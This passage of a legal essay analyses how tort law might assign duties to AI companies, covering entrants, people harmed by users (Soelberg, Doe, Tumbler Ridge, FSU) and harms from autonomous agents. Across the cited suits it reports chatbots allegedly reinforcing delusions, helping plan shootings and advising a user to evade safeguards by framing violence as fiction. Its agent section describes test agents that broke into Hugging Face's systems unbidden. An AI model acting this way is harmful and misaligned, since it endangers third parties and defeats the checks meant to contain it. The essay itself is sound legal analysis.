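- A man whom the company banned for harassing other users returns under a new name, asks an ordinary question about medicine and receives a dangerous dose.

The table treats all five as trespassers and assumes that the state accepts the Second Restatement's exceptions.

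| User | Second Restatement | § 52's "flagrant" test | Single standard with reduced damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious teenager | Reasonable care if he was too young to see the danger; otherwise at least a warning | Not flagrant: reasonable care | Should win, with a modest reduction |
| Security researcher | Reasonable care in operating the robot | Probably not flagrant: reasonable care | Should win, with a larger reduction |
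| Suicidal user | Reasonable care if the company had reason to know of him; otherwise probably nothing | Not flagrant: reasonable care | Depends on the warning signs; courts may disagree about the reduction |
| Persistent fraudster | Probably a warning of the hidden danger | Flagrant: no wilful or wanton injury | Likely to lose, or to recover very little |
| Banned user who returns | At least a warning of the hidden danger | Could go either way | Should win, with little or no reduction |

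The teenager's age helps him under all three rules, because courts usually compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonable child of the same age. The researcher gets no such allowance, and because she was looking for faults and should have kept clear of the arm, a jury might assign her half the blame. If the company had publicly invited people to test the robot and she had followed its conditions, she would have been an invitee.

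The suicidal user is the hardest case. The exception for constant trespassers doesn't fit him, because he knew the information was dangerous and wanted it for that reason. His claim under the Second Restatement therefore depends on whether the company had reason to know about him. A single request presented as fiction might reveal nothing, since novelists ask about suicide too. If he had spent the previous week describing his despair, the company would have had much more reason to doubt that the request was for fiction. His claim would be stronger under § 52, which requires reasonable care even toward a flagrant trespasser who appears to be in danger and unable to protect himself.

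Under a single standard, a court would also have to decide whether a suicidal person can be at fault for the act the precautions should have prevented. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police*, the English case about a prisoner's suicide that Lord Hoffmann cited, the House of Lords halved the damages. Some American courts refuse to reduce damages at all when a hospital has taken charge of a suicidal patient, because preventing self-harm was the hospital's task. A chatbot company rarely has that much control, but one that recognised the crisis and continued the conversation would have a weak case for a large reduction.

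Surprisingly, the fraudster does better under the old rules than under § 52. Section 335 applies regardless of why a trespasser came, so the fraudster is entitled to the same warning as someone who is lost. A single standard might not help him much. The trial judge in *Revill* would have refused compensation for an injury "closely interwoven" with the crime, and the fraudster was injured while making the tool for his. The appeal judges were more generous to burglars, but many American courts bar claims that arise directly from the claimant's own serious crime.

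The banned user has defied the company as openly as the commuter in Christie's example defied the garden's owner, so a court could call him flagrant. But he asked a question any customer might ask and got the same bad answer. Under a single standard, his fault reduces his damages only if it contributed to the injury, and his harassment of other users did not. The result would be different if the company had banned him because he kept acting on dangerous medical advice, since he would have had a personal warning of the risk that injured him.

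## People harmed by a user

A bystander whom a user attacks has never entered the AI service, and so does not fit any of the three categories of entrant. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut in August 2025 after hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT. Her estate is suing OpenAI. It would be odd if the care the company owed her depended on whether her son had paid for his account or followed its terms.

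### What an occupier owes people outside the land

Land law has separate rules for people outside the land, and these don't depend on a person's status. If the shopkeeper's sign falls on a man in the street, it doesn't matter whether he was coming to buy something or to break in.

Under § 364 of the Second Restatement, an occupier is liable when a structure or other artificial condition on the land causes physical harm to people outside it, if the occupier should have realised that the condition posed an unreasonable risk to them. The section covers dangers that the occupier created or allowed someone else to create. It also covers dangers that an intruder created, if the occupier knows or should know about them and doesn't take reasonable care to make them safe. The next sections deal with disrepair and roadside hazards. Under § 371, an occupier's liability for activities on the land is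 the same as if they had taken place on neutral ground.

Under § 54 of the Third Restatement, an occupier owes reasonable care for artificial conditions and conduct on the land that pose a risk of physical harm to people or property outside it. The duty is narrower only for natural conditions, such as loose rocks, on non-commercial land.

An occupier owes more protection to a stranger on the pavement than to a dinner guest, because its duty to the stranger covers dangers it should have discovered as well as those it knew about. The arguments for owing some entrants less are that they chose to come in or came in without permission, and neither applies to someone who stayed outside.

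### When another person commits the harm

A user's violence differs from a falling sign because another person chose to commit it. Under § 315 of the Second Restatement, nobody generally has a duty to control someone else's conduct to prevent physical harm. But a defendant may have to control a dangerous person if the two have a special relationship, and a victim may have a right to the defendant's protection if those two have one.

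One such relationship is between an occupier and someone the occupier lets use land or movable property. Under § 318, the occupier must, if present, take reasonable care to stop that person from intentionally harming others or creating an unreasonable risk of bodily harm. The duty applies only if the occupier has reason to know that it can control the person, and knows or has reason to see that control is needed. For example, a host who sees a guest throwing bottles from the balcony must take reasonable care to stop the guest.

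An AI company's servers are movable property that users of a hosted model use with the company's permission, and the company can end a session at any moment. But a host's duty concerns what a guest does with the host's premises or belongings, not an assault the guest commits at home a month later. Section 318 would fit a user who produces threatening messages on the service much better than one who discusses guns there and later shoots people somewhere else.

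Section 41 of the Third Restatement gives a non-exhaustive list of other relationships that create a duty to third parties: parents with dependent children, custodians with people in their custody, employers with employees whose jobs help them cause harm, and mental health professionals with patients.

The duty of mental health professionals comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, then let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October he killed her.

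The California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. That might mean warning the victim or telling the police. The court recognized the importance of confidentiality but said it must give way when the public is in danger.

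A court could put a chatbot company in the same position as Poddar's psychologist by adding its relationship with users to § 41's open list, but that would extend the law rather than apply an established category. Some claimants say that ChatGPT in effect practises psychology, and users certainly tell it things they tell nobody else. But a therapist has a limited number of patients and a trained judgement about each one, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has neither. The company controls users' access to a service, which is much less control than a parent has over a child or a prison over an inmate.

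Later California law also narrowed *Tarasoff*. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a juvenile offender who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood. He killed one within a day of his release. The court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not named a particular child and a warning to the whole neighbourhood would have done little good. In 1985 the state legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient had told the therapist of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

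### Trespassers who start a fire next door

English and Scottish law reached a similar position in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a case closer to the problem of users who evade a ban. Littlewoods had bought a disused cinema in Dunfermline, planning to replace it with a supermarket. Youths kept getting in, and some had tried to light fires, but nobody told the company or the police. In July 1976 intruders burned the cinema down, and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings, including a church.

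The House of Lords held that Littlewoods was not liable. Lord Goff thought the common law imposed no general duty to prevent strangers from harming one's neighbours, but he described situations in which an occupier would be liable. One is when the occupier knows, or has the means of knowing, that intruders have created a fire risk on the property and fails to take reasonable steps against it. Another is when the occupier keeps something dangerous that intruders could easily set off. His example was a villager who stores fireworks for a display in an unlocked shed next to a neighbour's house, when everyone in the village knows they are there.

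Much therefore depends on whether an AI model is more like an empty cinema or a shed full of fireworks. A model that will help anyone plan an attack is closer to the fireworks, and good safeguards work like a lock on the shed. Lord Goff's exception for known risks would also apply to a user who returned after the company banned them. That user no longer has permission to use the service, so § 318 doesn't fit, but the company may still know about the danger or have the means of knowing.

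### Handing something to a dangerous person

Negligent entrustment is the usual claim against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. Under § 390 of the Second Restatement, a person who supplies a movable object for someone else's use is liable if he knows or has reason to know that the recipient is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way, for reasons such as youth or inexperience. The claim doesn't depend on a special relationship, because lending the car is itself careless.

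Section 308 fits a hosted chatbot better than a rule limited to movable objects that the defendant hands over, because it also covers letting someone take part in an activity under the defendant's control when the defendant knows or should know that he is likely to endanger others. Under either rule, the supplier must have reason to suspect the particular person. A company that opens an account for a stranger has no such reason, but one that restores an account it closed for violent content may have strong reason.

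### Helping to cause violence and failing to stop it

A bystander can claim that an AI company helped cause the violence by designing a chatbot that encouraged the attacker's delusions or helped him plan. She can also claim that the company failed to act, by not warning anyone or not cutting off his access. Section 315 restricts claims about failure to act much more than claims about design.

*Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022) is the most useful precedent on design. Snapchat, a photo messaging app, had a "Speed Filter" that displayed how fast the user was moving. Wentworth and Karen Maynard alleged that a driver was using it at more than 100 miles per hour when she hit their car, leaving Wentworth with permanent brain damage. The Georgia Court of Appeals rejected their claim, holding that a manufacturer had no duty to design against another person's intentional misuse. The state's supreme court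 reversed. It held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care in choosing a design to reduce foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and it left causation to the lower court.

The Maynards didn't have to be Snapchat users, and the company had no special relationship with the driver. Someone injured by a ChatGPT user could similarly argue that OpenAI should have foreseen how its design would affect violent or deluded people. But courts are more willing to find that a deliberate killing breaks the chain of causation than that reckless driving does, though less so when the risk of that very crime is what made the design careless.

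The chatbot's words also raise the free speech problem, which the number on Snapchat's filter hardly did. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, a law professor's blog post, lists American decisions that rejected negligence claims over violent games, songs and films. In one, viewers of a television film copied its scene of a sexual attack on a child. The post argues that AI output should have the same protection as those works.

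An older California case points the other way. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced each other to find him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, which had encouraged the behaviour that killed the driver. The court held that the First Amendment did not excuse physical injury merely because words had caused it.

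A chatbot resembles the radio station more than the film in that it replies to one person about the plans he has just described, whereas the film was the same for everyone who watched it. The comparison is strongest where the chatbot urged violence or improved a plan, and weak where it gave a neutral answer to a question that thousands of people ask.

### California's two steps for a duty to protect

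Claims about failure to act don't depend on penalising speech, but they must overcome the no-duty rule in § 315. *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) set out how California courts should decide them. Three young taekwondo athletes sued the sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee, alleging that their coach had sexually abused them. A court must first ask whether a special relationship, or some other circumstance, creates a duty to protect. The court considers whether the *Rowland* factors, such as foreseeability and the burden on the defendant, justify limiting that duty only if it finds one.

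This order matters because the *Rowland* factors can remove or limit a duty but can't create one. The claim against the governing body survived because that body had a special relationship with the athletes, while the claim against the Olympic Committee failed for lack of one, however foreseeable the abuse may have been. A claimant who relies only on OpenAI's ability to foresee a shooting would lose at the first step.

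Someone who says the company helped create the danger can skip that step, since California imposes a general duty of reasonable care on people's own conduct. But *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023) shows that such a claim can still fail. Robert Kuciemba said he caught COVID-19 because his employer broke local health rules by moving exposed workers to his building site. He infected his wife, Corby, who became seriously ill. The California Supreme Court accepted that infections at home were foreseeable but held that the employer owed her no duty, because almost any business could face such claims and the burden on employers, courts and the public would be too great.

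OpenAI could make a similar argument about the number of people its users might hurt, but the comparison has limits. It is very hard to prove where someone caught a common virus, whereas a chat log records what the user asked and what the model answered. The court in *Kuciemba* was also worried that the class of possible victims had no clear limit, but that class is small when a user has named his target.

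### Soelberg's estate and his mother's estate

The estates of both Soelberg, the user, and Adams, whom he killed, have sued. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2025. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court on 29 December. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Lyons alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. She says it eventually convinced him that his mother wanted to kill him.

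The estates make the same legal claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. "Failure to warn" here mainly means not telling the public about the product's risks, which is different from *Tarasoff*'s duty to protect an intended victim. Under the land rules, the estates would be in different positions. Soelberg was an entrant, so OpenAI could rely on its terms of service and ask a jury to reduce his estate's damages because of his own conduct. Adams did not agree to any terms that would bind her in this dispute, and nobody could reasonably blame her for her son's delusions.

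In March OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit in favour of the state one. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which allows a federal court to step aside in exceptional circumstances when a parallel state case is likely to resolve everything. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that a court might find that the model encouraged violence towards other people in a way that caused Adams's death without finding that it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused her son's. OpenAI's knowledge of the two risks might also differ.

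The judge did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to Soelberg or his mother. Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, lists the ruling as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is accurate but could suggest that he found the claims legally sound. His reasoning does support deciding these cases without sorting claimants into categories. A company's duty could depend on which risk it knew about and what it did to reduce that risk, whether the victim was the user or his mother.

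The federal suit has gone ahead separately. Adams's suit is among the coordinated cases in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge there had paused proceedings until a trial judge took over. The trial judge, Ethan Schulman, does not appear to have ruled on whether OpenAI owes a duty to people outside the service. Even if a court finds that the duty existed, both estates will have to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the deaths. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence claims to depend largely on causation. The parties will dispute Soelberg's previous mental health and what he would have done without the chatbot.

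### *Doe v. OpenAI*

Jane Doe, the woman who sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend in April 2026, says that OpenAI had repeated warnings about him. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), her lawyers' request for an emergency order, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he had cured sleep apnoea and that she was manipulating him. It also produced dozens of pseudo-psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients. The filing gives this sequence of events:

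- In August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal. The next day it restored his access and apologised for the inconvenience.
- On 13 November Doe sent OpenAI a notice of abuse that named him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but she saw none.
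- He left voicemails threatening her physical safety, and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat that he sent to her and her family.
- In January 2026 he was arrested and faced four felony counts. A court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release in April because the state had delayed his transfer to a mental health facility.

Doe's lawyers try to avoid § 315 by arguing that OpenAI put her in danger. They cite *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), in which an officer told a driver to stop in the middle of a motorway and a truck hit the car. The California Supreme Court held that a person must not expose others to an unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct. That reasoning fits the reports ChatGPT wrote about Doe, but it fits less well with her complaint that OpenAI failed to warn her, because a bystander who merely stays silent has not created the danger.

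Restoring the account falls somewhere between these, and it is the best evidence for her claim of negligent entrustment, because OpenAI had banned him and then let him back in. The company could answer that a human reviewer honestly concluded that the automated ban was a mistake. Even if that conclusion was reasonable in August, it was harder to maintain after her notice in November, in which she told OpenAI who he was, what he was doing and to whom.

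The kind of harm Doe alleges is a separate difficulty. She describes severe emotional distress, including panic attacks and twice considering suicide, but no physical injury. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that most of her claims will succeed, because negligence law compensates distress alone only in a narrow range of cases. It says she might have a better claim for defamation, which she hadn't brought, because ChatGPT allegedly produced false and damaging statements about her.

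OpenAI agreed to suspend the man's accounts, but did not agree to alert other potential victims or to tell Doe if he tried to return. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government. The order did not settle whether OpenAI had owed Doe a duty in 2025.

### The Tumbler Ridge shootings

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she had opened another. The company has said that it considered telling the police about her but did not, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*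 (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not told the police.

By September there were 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the latest 30 on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province filed its own suit in California on 21 September over OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

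The claimants accuse OpenAI of failing to act and of defective design. On failure to act, they have evidence that most bystanders would lack, since OpenAI's staff had noticed the account and discussed calling the police. But *Thompson* is a serious obstacle if California law applies. Unless the chats identified particular people or the school, there was nobody to warn except the police, and the court in *Thompson* held that the county had no duty to warn the police either. The claimants could reply that warning the police about one named person is more useful than warning a whole neighbourhood, because the police can investigate her and her access to guns.

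OpenAI could also argue that it had cut off her access. Under Lord Goff's approach, its liability would then depend on whether it knew, or had the means of knowing, that she had come back. A second account with the same payment details, phone number or device would make that easy to prove. If she had changed all of them, a ban might have been the most the company could do by itself, and the question would again be whether it should have called the police.

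The claim about design doesn't depend on her second account. One complaint alleges that the GPT-4o model was "built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts", according to Michigan Public (2026). *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional, and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. If that is accurate, OpenAI will struggle to argue that she defeated its precautions without ChatGPT's help.

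OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits so that the claimants can sue in British Columbia. It argues that the case concerns the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also argues that much of the evidence on causation is in the province, where a California court cannot order its production (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The point about evidence is fair for the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting eight months later depends on what the local police would have done with it. But the evidence on how OpenAI designed the model and why it did not report to the police is mostly in California, and the province has chosen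 to sue there.

A move to Canada could also change the law that applies. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), a guest drove away drunk from a private New Year's Eve party and hit another car, leaving Zoe Childs paralysed. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts owed her no duty. Bars do owe a duty to other road users, and the court distinguished them from private hosts because bars can monitor what customers drink and profit from selling it. An AI company can monitor its users and profits from them too. Under the Canadian rule, the duty depends on the kind of host, and Childs's relationship with the hosts played no part.

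In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the chat logs released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT answered a user who had told it she was a minor with mental health problems. This suggests that the chatbot's design will matter at least as much as OpenAI's not calling the police, but the judge did not decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

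### The Florida State University suit

Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two people killed in the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Her suit against OpenAI relies more on the help ChatGPT allegedly gave the gunman than on any warning the company ignored. State authorities say ChatGPT told him when and where he would find the most people on campus, what gun and ammunition to use, and that an attack attracts more media attention if children are involved (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into the company, and a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

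OpenAI argues that the case should be dismissed because it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. This argument is strong against a claim that it should have called the police. The reported allegations do not mention a flagged account or notice of abuse, the facts that make Doe's claim and the Tumbler Ridge claims unusual.

Not knowing the shooter is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI released a chatbot that would help plan a shooting, because Snapchat didn't know the driver who hit the Maynards either. Joshi can also cite the Florida rule that Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*, under which anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others has a duty to control that risk. OpenAI can reply that Florida courts usually require a defendant to have had control over the place, the criminal or the instrument he used before they make it answer for someone else's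 crime. It will say that the instrument here was a gun. No court appears to have ruled on the motion yet.

Joshi's case would also test how much each answer must contribute to the harm. Many people ask when a student union is busy, and the answer alone harms no one, but the same question may suggest a planned attack when it follows others about ammunition and publicity. A jury would need the whole conversation to decide whether a reasonably designed model should have detected the pattern and stopped answering.

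### Would a duty to warn require mass surveillance?

The main objection to a duty to warn is that a company could comply only by monitoring all its users. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users and one in a million, or 800 people, is planning serious violence. Software that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users would find 720 planners and flag about 800,000 people who were not planning violence. More than 99.9% of its alerts would be false. If the company reported every alert to the police, officers would be visiting novelists, frightened teenagers and people who had lost their temper, and would have little time for other work.

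To review the alerts first, employees or contractors would have to read hundreds of thousands of private conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users are already suing OpenAI, alleging that outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. People who expect to be reported to the police may also stop mentioning violent thoughts, and so lose any chance that the chatbot would direct them to help. Justice Clark made the same objection in his dissent in *Tarasoff*, where he feared that patients would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, and that violence would increase.

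The usual reply is that the duty could be limited to actual knowledge. A company would not have to search for dangerous users, but it would have to take reasonable steps once its staff had concluded that a user posed a serious danger to others. This would leave almost all of the 800,000 people unaffected and add little to the company's work, because the staff would already have read the conversation. OpenAI has promised the Canadian government that it will strengthen its procedure for referring cases to the police, as Doe's lawyers pointed out, so it can hardly argue that referrals are impossible.

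A company would still need some discretion. Closing an account requires less certainty than reporting its owner to the police, since a mistaken report may bring armed officers to the door and is far worse than the inconvenience of a mistaken ban. In doubtful cases, reasonable care might mean keeping the account closed and looking for new ones opened by the same person. It might also mean warning a named target when the threat seems credible, and calling the police when violence seems likely or imminent. US law on stored electronic messages already lets service providers disclose them to the authorities if they believe in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not even shown that this law applied to ChatGPT.

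A rule based on actual knowledge would protect a company that never reviewed its alerts, because the company would never acquire the knowledge. The same flaw protected the owner of the Houston staircase. Tim Marple, who used to work on threat detection at OpenAI, told Michigan Public that Tumbler Ridge demonstrated the "moral hazard" of leaving such decisions to the company. The law could reduce the advantage of not looking by treating a company as knowing what it had been told directly, as OpenAI was in Doe's notice, and by not excusing it for ignoring its own most serious alerts. A company that reviewed nothing would still have to answer for its design, because a claim like the Maynards' doesn't depend on whether the company knew who the user was.

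## People harmed by an AI agent's own actions

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No user or OpenAI employee had asked them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The company therefore can't point to another person who chose to do it, as it can when a user like Soelberg commits violence.

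### The agent as the trespasser

When a user sues an AI company, the company is in the occupier's position and the user is the entrant. These roles reverse when an agent acts in the world. Hugging Face controlled the premises, and OpenAI's agents entered without permission. A delivery robot that drives into someone's garden is also an entrant.

The status rules can't settle such a case, because they set what an occupier owes to people who come in. Trespass law sets what an intruder owes the occupier. Anyone who deliberately enters another person's land without permission is liable, even if they do no damage or believe the land is theirs. But a company whose agent strays has not deliberately entered anything. Under sections 165 and 166 of the Second Restatement, a defendant is liable for an unintended entry, including entry by a thing or another person, only if it causes harm and results from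 recklessness, negligence or an abnormally dangerous activity.

Trespass law protects computers less than land. Someone who walks across a field without permission is liable to the owner even if they do no harm. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), however, the California Supreme Court held that a former employee who sent emails criticising Intel to thousands of its staff had not trespassed on its computer system, because the messages neither damaged the system nor impaired its operation. Hacking statutes protect computers better, but they generally require proof that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally.

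An injured bystander has three main ways to hold the company liable. She can prove that it was careless, rely on a rule that doesn't require carelessness, or ask the court to treat the agent like the company's employee.

### Careless design and supervision

A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care in training, testing and monitoring the agent and in limiting its access. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the best foundation for AI liability, partly because it covers harm from models that nobody has sold. Product liability normally requires a sale or some other distribution, so it would not cover a model that escapes from a company's internal tests.

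The main drawback is that the bystander has to prove carelessness. The company holds most of the evidence, and she may struggle to find an expert to explain it. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent specialists used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to models.

She also gets nothing if the company took every reasonable precaution. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Drivers and surgeons also cause some injuries despite taking care, and the law mostly leaves those losses with the victims. The question is harder to dismiss when the remaining risk is large and the people exposed to it had no say in it.

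### Actions that nobody predicted

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an agent that controls a home's heating and kitchen appliances. The agent turns on the electric stove while the resident is asleep, and something nearby catches fire, injuring her. The developer will say that nobody could have foreseen this sequence of events. Her lawyer will describe the risk more generally, as the risk that an agent controlling a stove will start a fire. The result may depend on which description the court accepts.

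Two decisions show how much the description matters. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), an eight-year-old boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole in Edinburgh, and the vapour exploded and burned him. The House of Lords allowed his claim because a burn from the lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of hot liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim, holding that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not.

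Abungu argues that developers should not be able to rely on unpredictability they helped create. He attributes this unpredictability to "abstraction choices", decisions to favour a model's accuracy and efficiency over how well people can understand and predict it. He says courts should treat physical injuries by autonomous agents as foreseeable, whether they result from misuse, malfunction or misalignment (the agent pursuing something its makers did not intend).

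His proposal would mainly change the duty stage. States whose foreseeability rules already favour claimants would keep them. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and whether the harm was too remote, so a developer could escape liability for a bizarre accident.

The weak point is the word "choices", because no developer knows how to make a model that is both as capable as the best ones and fully predictable. A developer's only alternative may be not to build the model at all. But someone still chooses what the agent may control, and the household agent in Abungu's example didn't need the power to turn on a stove while everyone was asleep.

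Abungu limits his proposal to personal injury. It would not help a company like Hugging Face, whose computers the agents entered.

### Reservoirs, tigers and straying cattle

The best-known English rule of liability without fault comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands had a reservoir built for his mill in Lancashire. The water burst into old mine workings under the site and flooded Thomas Fletcher's colliery. Rylands himself had not been careless, but he was liable. In the lower court, Mr Justice Blackburn had reasoned that someone who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed, but limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

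A powerful model in a test environment is quite like the reservoir, because the company keeps it there for its own purposes and it does harm by getting out. But English courts have narrowed the rule. Since 1994 it has applied only where the kind of damage was foreseeable. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confirmed that the rule protects interests in land and does not cover personal injury, so a pedestrian injured by a runaway robot could not use it.

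American courts apply a related rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under § 20 of the Third Restatement, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Using an agent to book flights would fail the first condition. Testing a model's hacking ability with weakened safeguards might meet both if the likely harm included physical damage. As agents become more common, the rule could stop applying to them because they would no longer meet the second condition.

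Animals are a closer comparison, since they act for themselves. An owner is strictly liable for damage that straying cattle do on a neighbour's land and for injuries caused by a wild animal such as a tiger. The owner of a dog is strictly liable only if he knows or has reason to know that it is unusually dangerous. A company that has seen its agent break out of one test is like the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. But if strict liability depends on that knowledge, the company has a reason not to look for bad behaviour, the same problem as with the uninspected Houston staircase. Making companies strictly liable for every agent, as owners are for wild animals, would avoid this problem, but it would cover harmless agents too.

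Many western American states changed the rule on straying cattle so that, on open range, a farmer could claim for damage only if he had fenced the animals out. AI agents raise the same choice between requiring AI companies to contain them and requiring everyone else to secure their computers against them. Everyone will need better security anyway, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. That doesn't mean everyone else should pay for damage done by an agent whose owner is known.

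Under strict liability, bystanders don't have to prove what went wrong inside a company, and the company pays even for accidents that care could not have prevented. But companies might then withhold tools that benefit everyone, such as those that find security flaws before criminals do. This is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence standard.

### The agent as an employee

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. It can be liable even when the employee disobeyed orders. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to block a rival's omnibus and overturned it, although his employer had forbidden this kind of obstruction. The company was liable because he was competing for passengers on its behalf. An AI agent that breaks the rules to finish its task is in much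 the same position as the driver.

Another of Abungu's examples shows the appeal of treating agents this way. A hospital's agent schedules operations and gives a critically ill heart patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. If a human scheduler had carelessly made that mistake, the hospital would be liable without proof that its managers were at fault. It would be odd if the hospital could reduce its liability by replacing the scheduler with software.

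However, an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent is not a legal person. Ramakrishnan doesn't think this is a serious obstacle when an agent does something that would be an intentional wrong if a person did it. He thinks an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

Carelessness is harder to define. A court could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but once most doctors use the model, the court would be comparing the model with itself. There may be no comparable human for an assistant that runs a whole house.

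A court would also have to decide who the agent's employer was. The hospital gave the agent its work, but the developer trained it, and a testing firm's poor work might have caused the error. Ramakrishnan argues that the court should instead ask whether each company took reasonable care.

### Ramakrishnan's two proposals

Negligence law may also leave people without a claim when an agent causes them only financial loss. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an agent that is told to keep an online business profitable and does so by defrauding a stranger. Even if the developer carelessly failed to test the agent for this tendency, the stranger probably has no negligence claim, because he has lost only money and has no special relationship with the developer. Similarly, if a famous stock trader's parrot escapes and chatters about the market, someone who loses money by following its tips has no claim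 against the trader.

Ramakrishnan first proposes that developers should owe a duty of care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. This would cover some financial and emotional harm without making companies liable for all of it. A developer that carelessly released a model that sexually traumatised a child could be liable for the child's distress, but a company that withdrew a chatbot would not be liable for its users' grief.

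He argues that developers made these agents and have promised governments to guard against such behaviour. For support, he cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a negligent supervision claim proceed against an investment bank over an employee's fraud. The loss was purely financial, but the court emphasised that the bank knew or should have known of the risk the employee posed.

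His second proposal would make carelessness easier to prove. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by who couldn't say why it had fallen. The court held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan would similarly let a jury infer carelessness when a model behaves like a serious human wrongdoer or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. The claimant would still have to prove injury and causation. The developer could offer evidence that it had been careful, and in a stronger version of the proposal it would have to prove that it had been.

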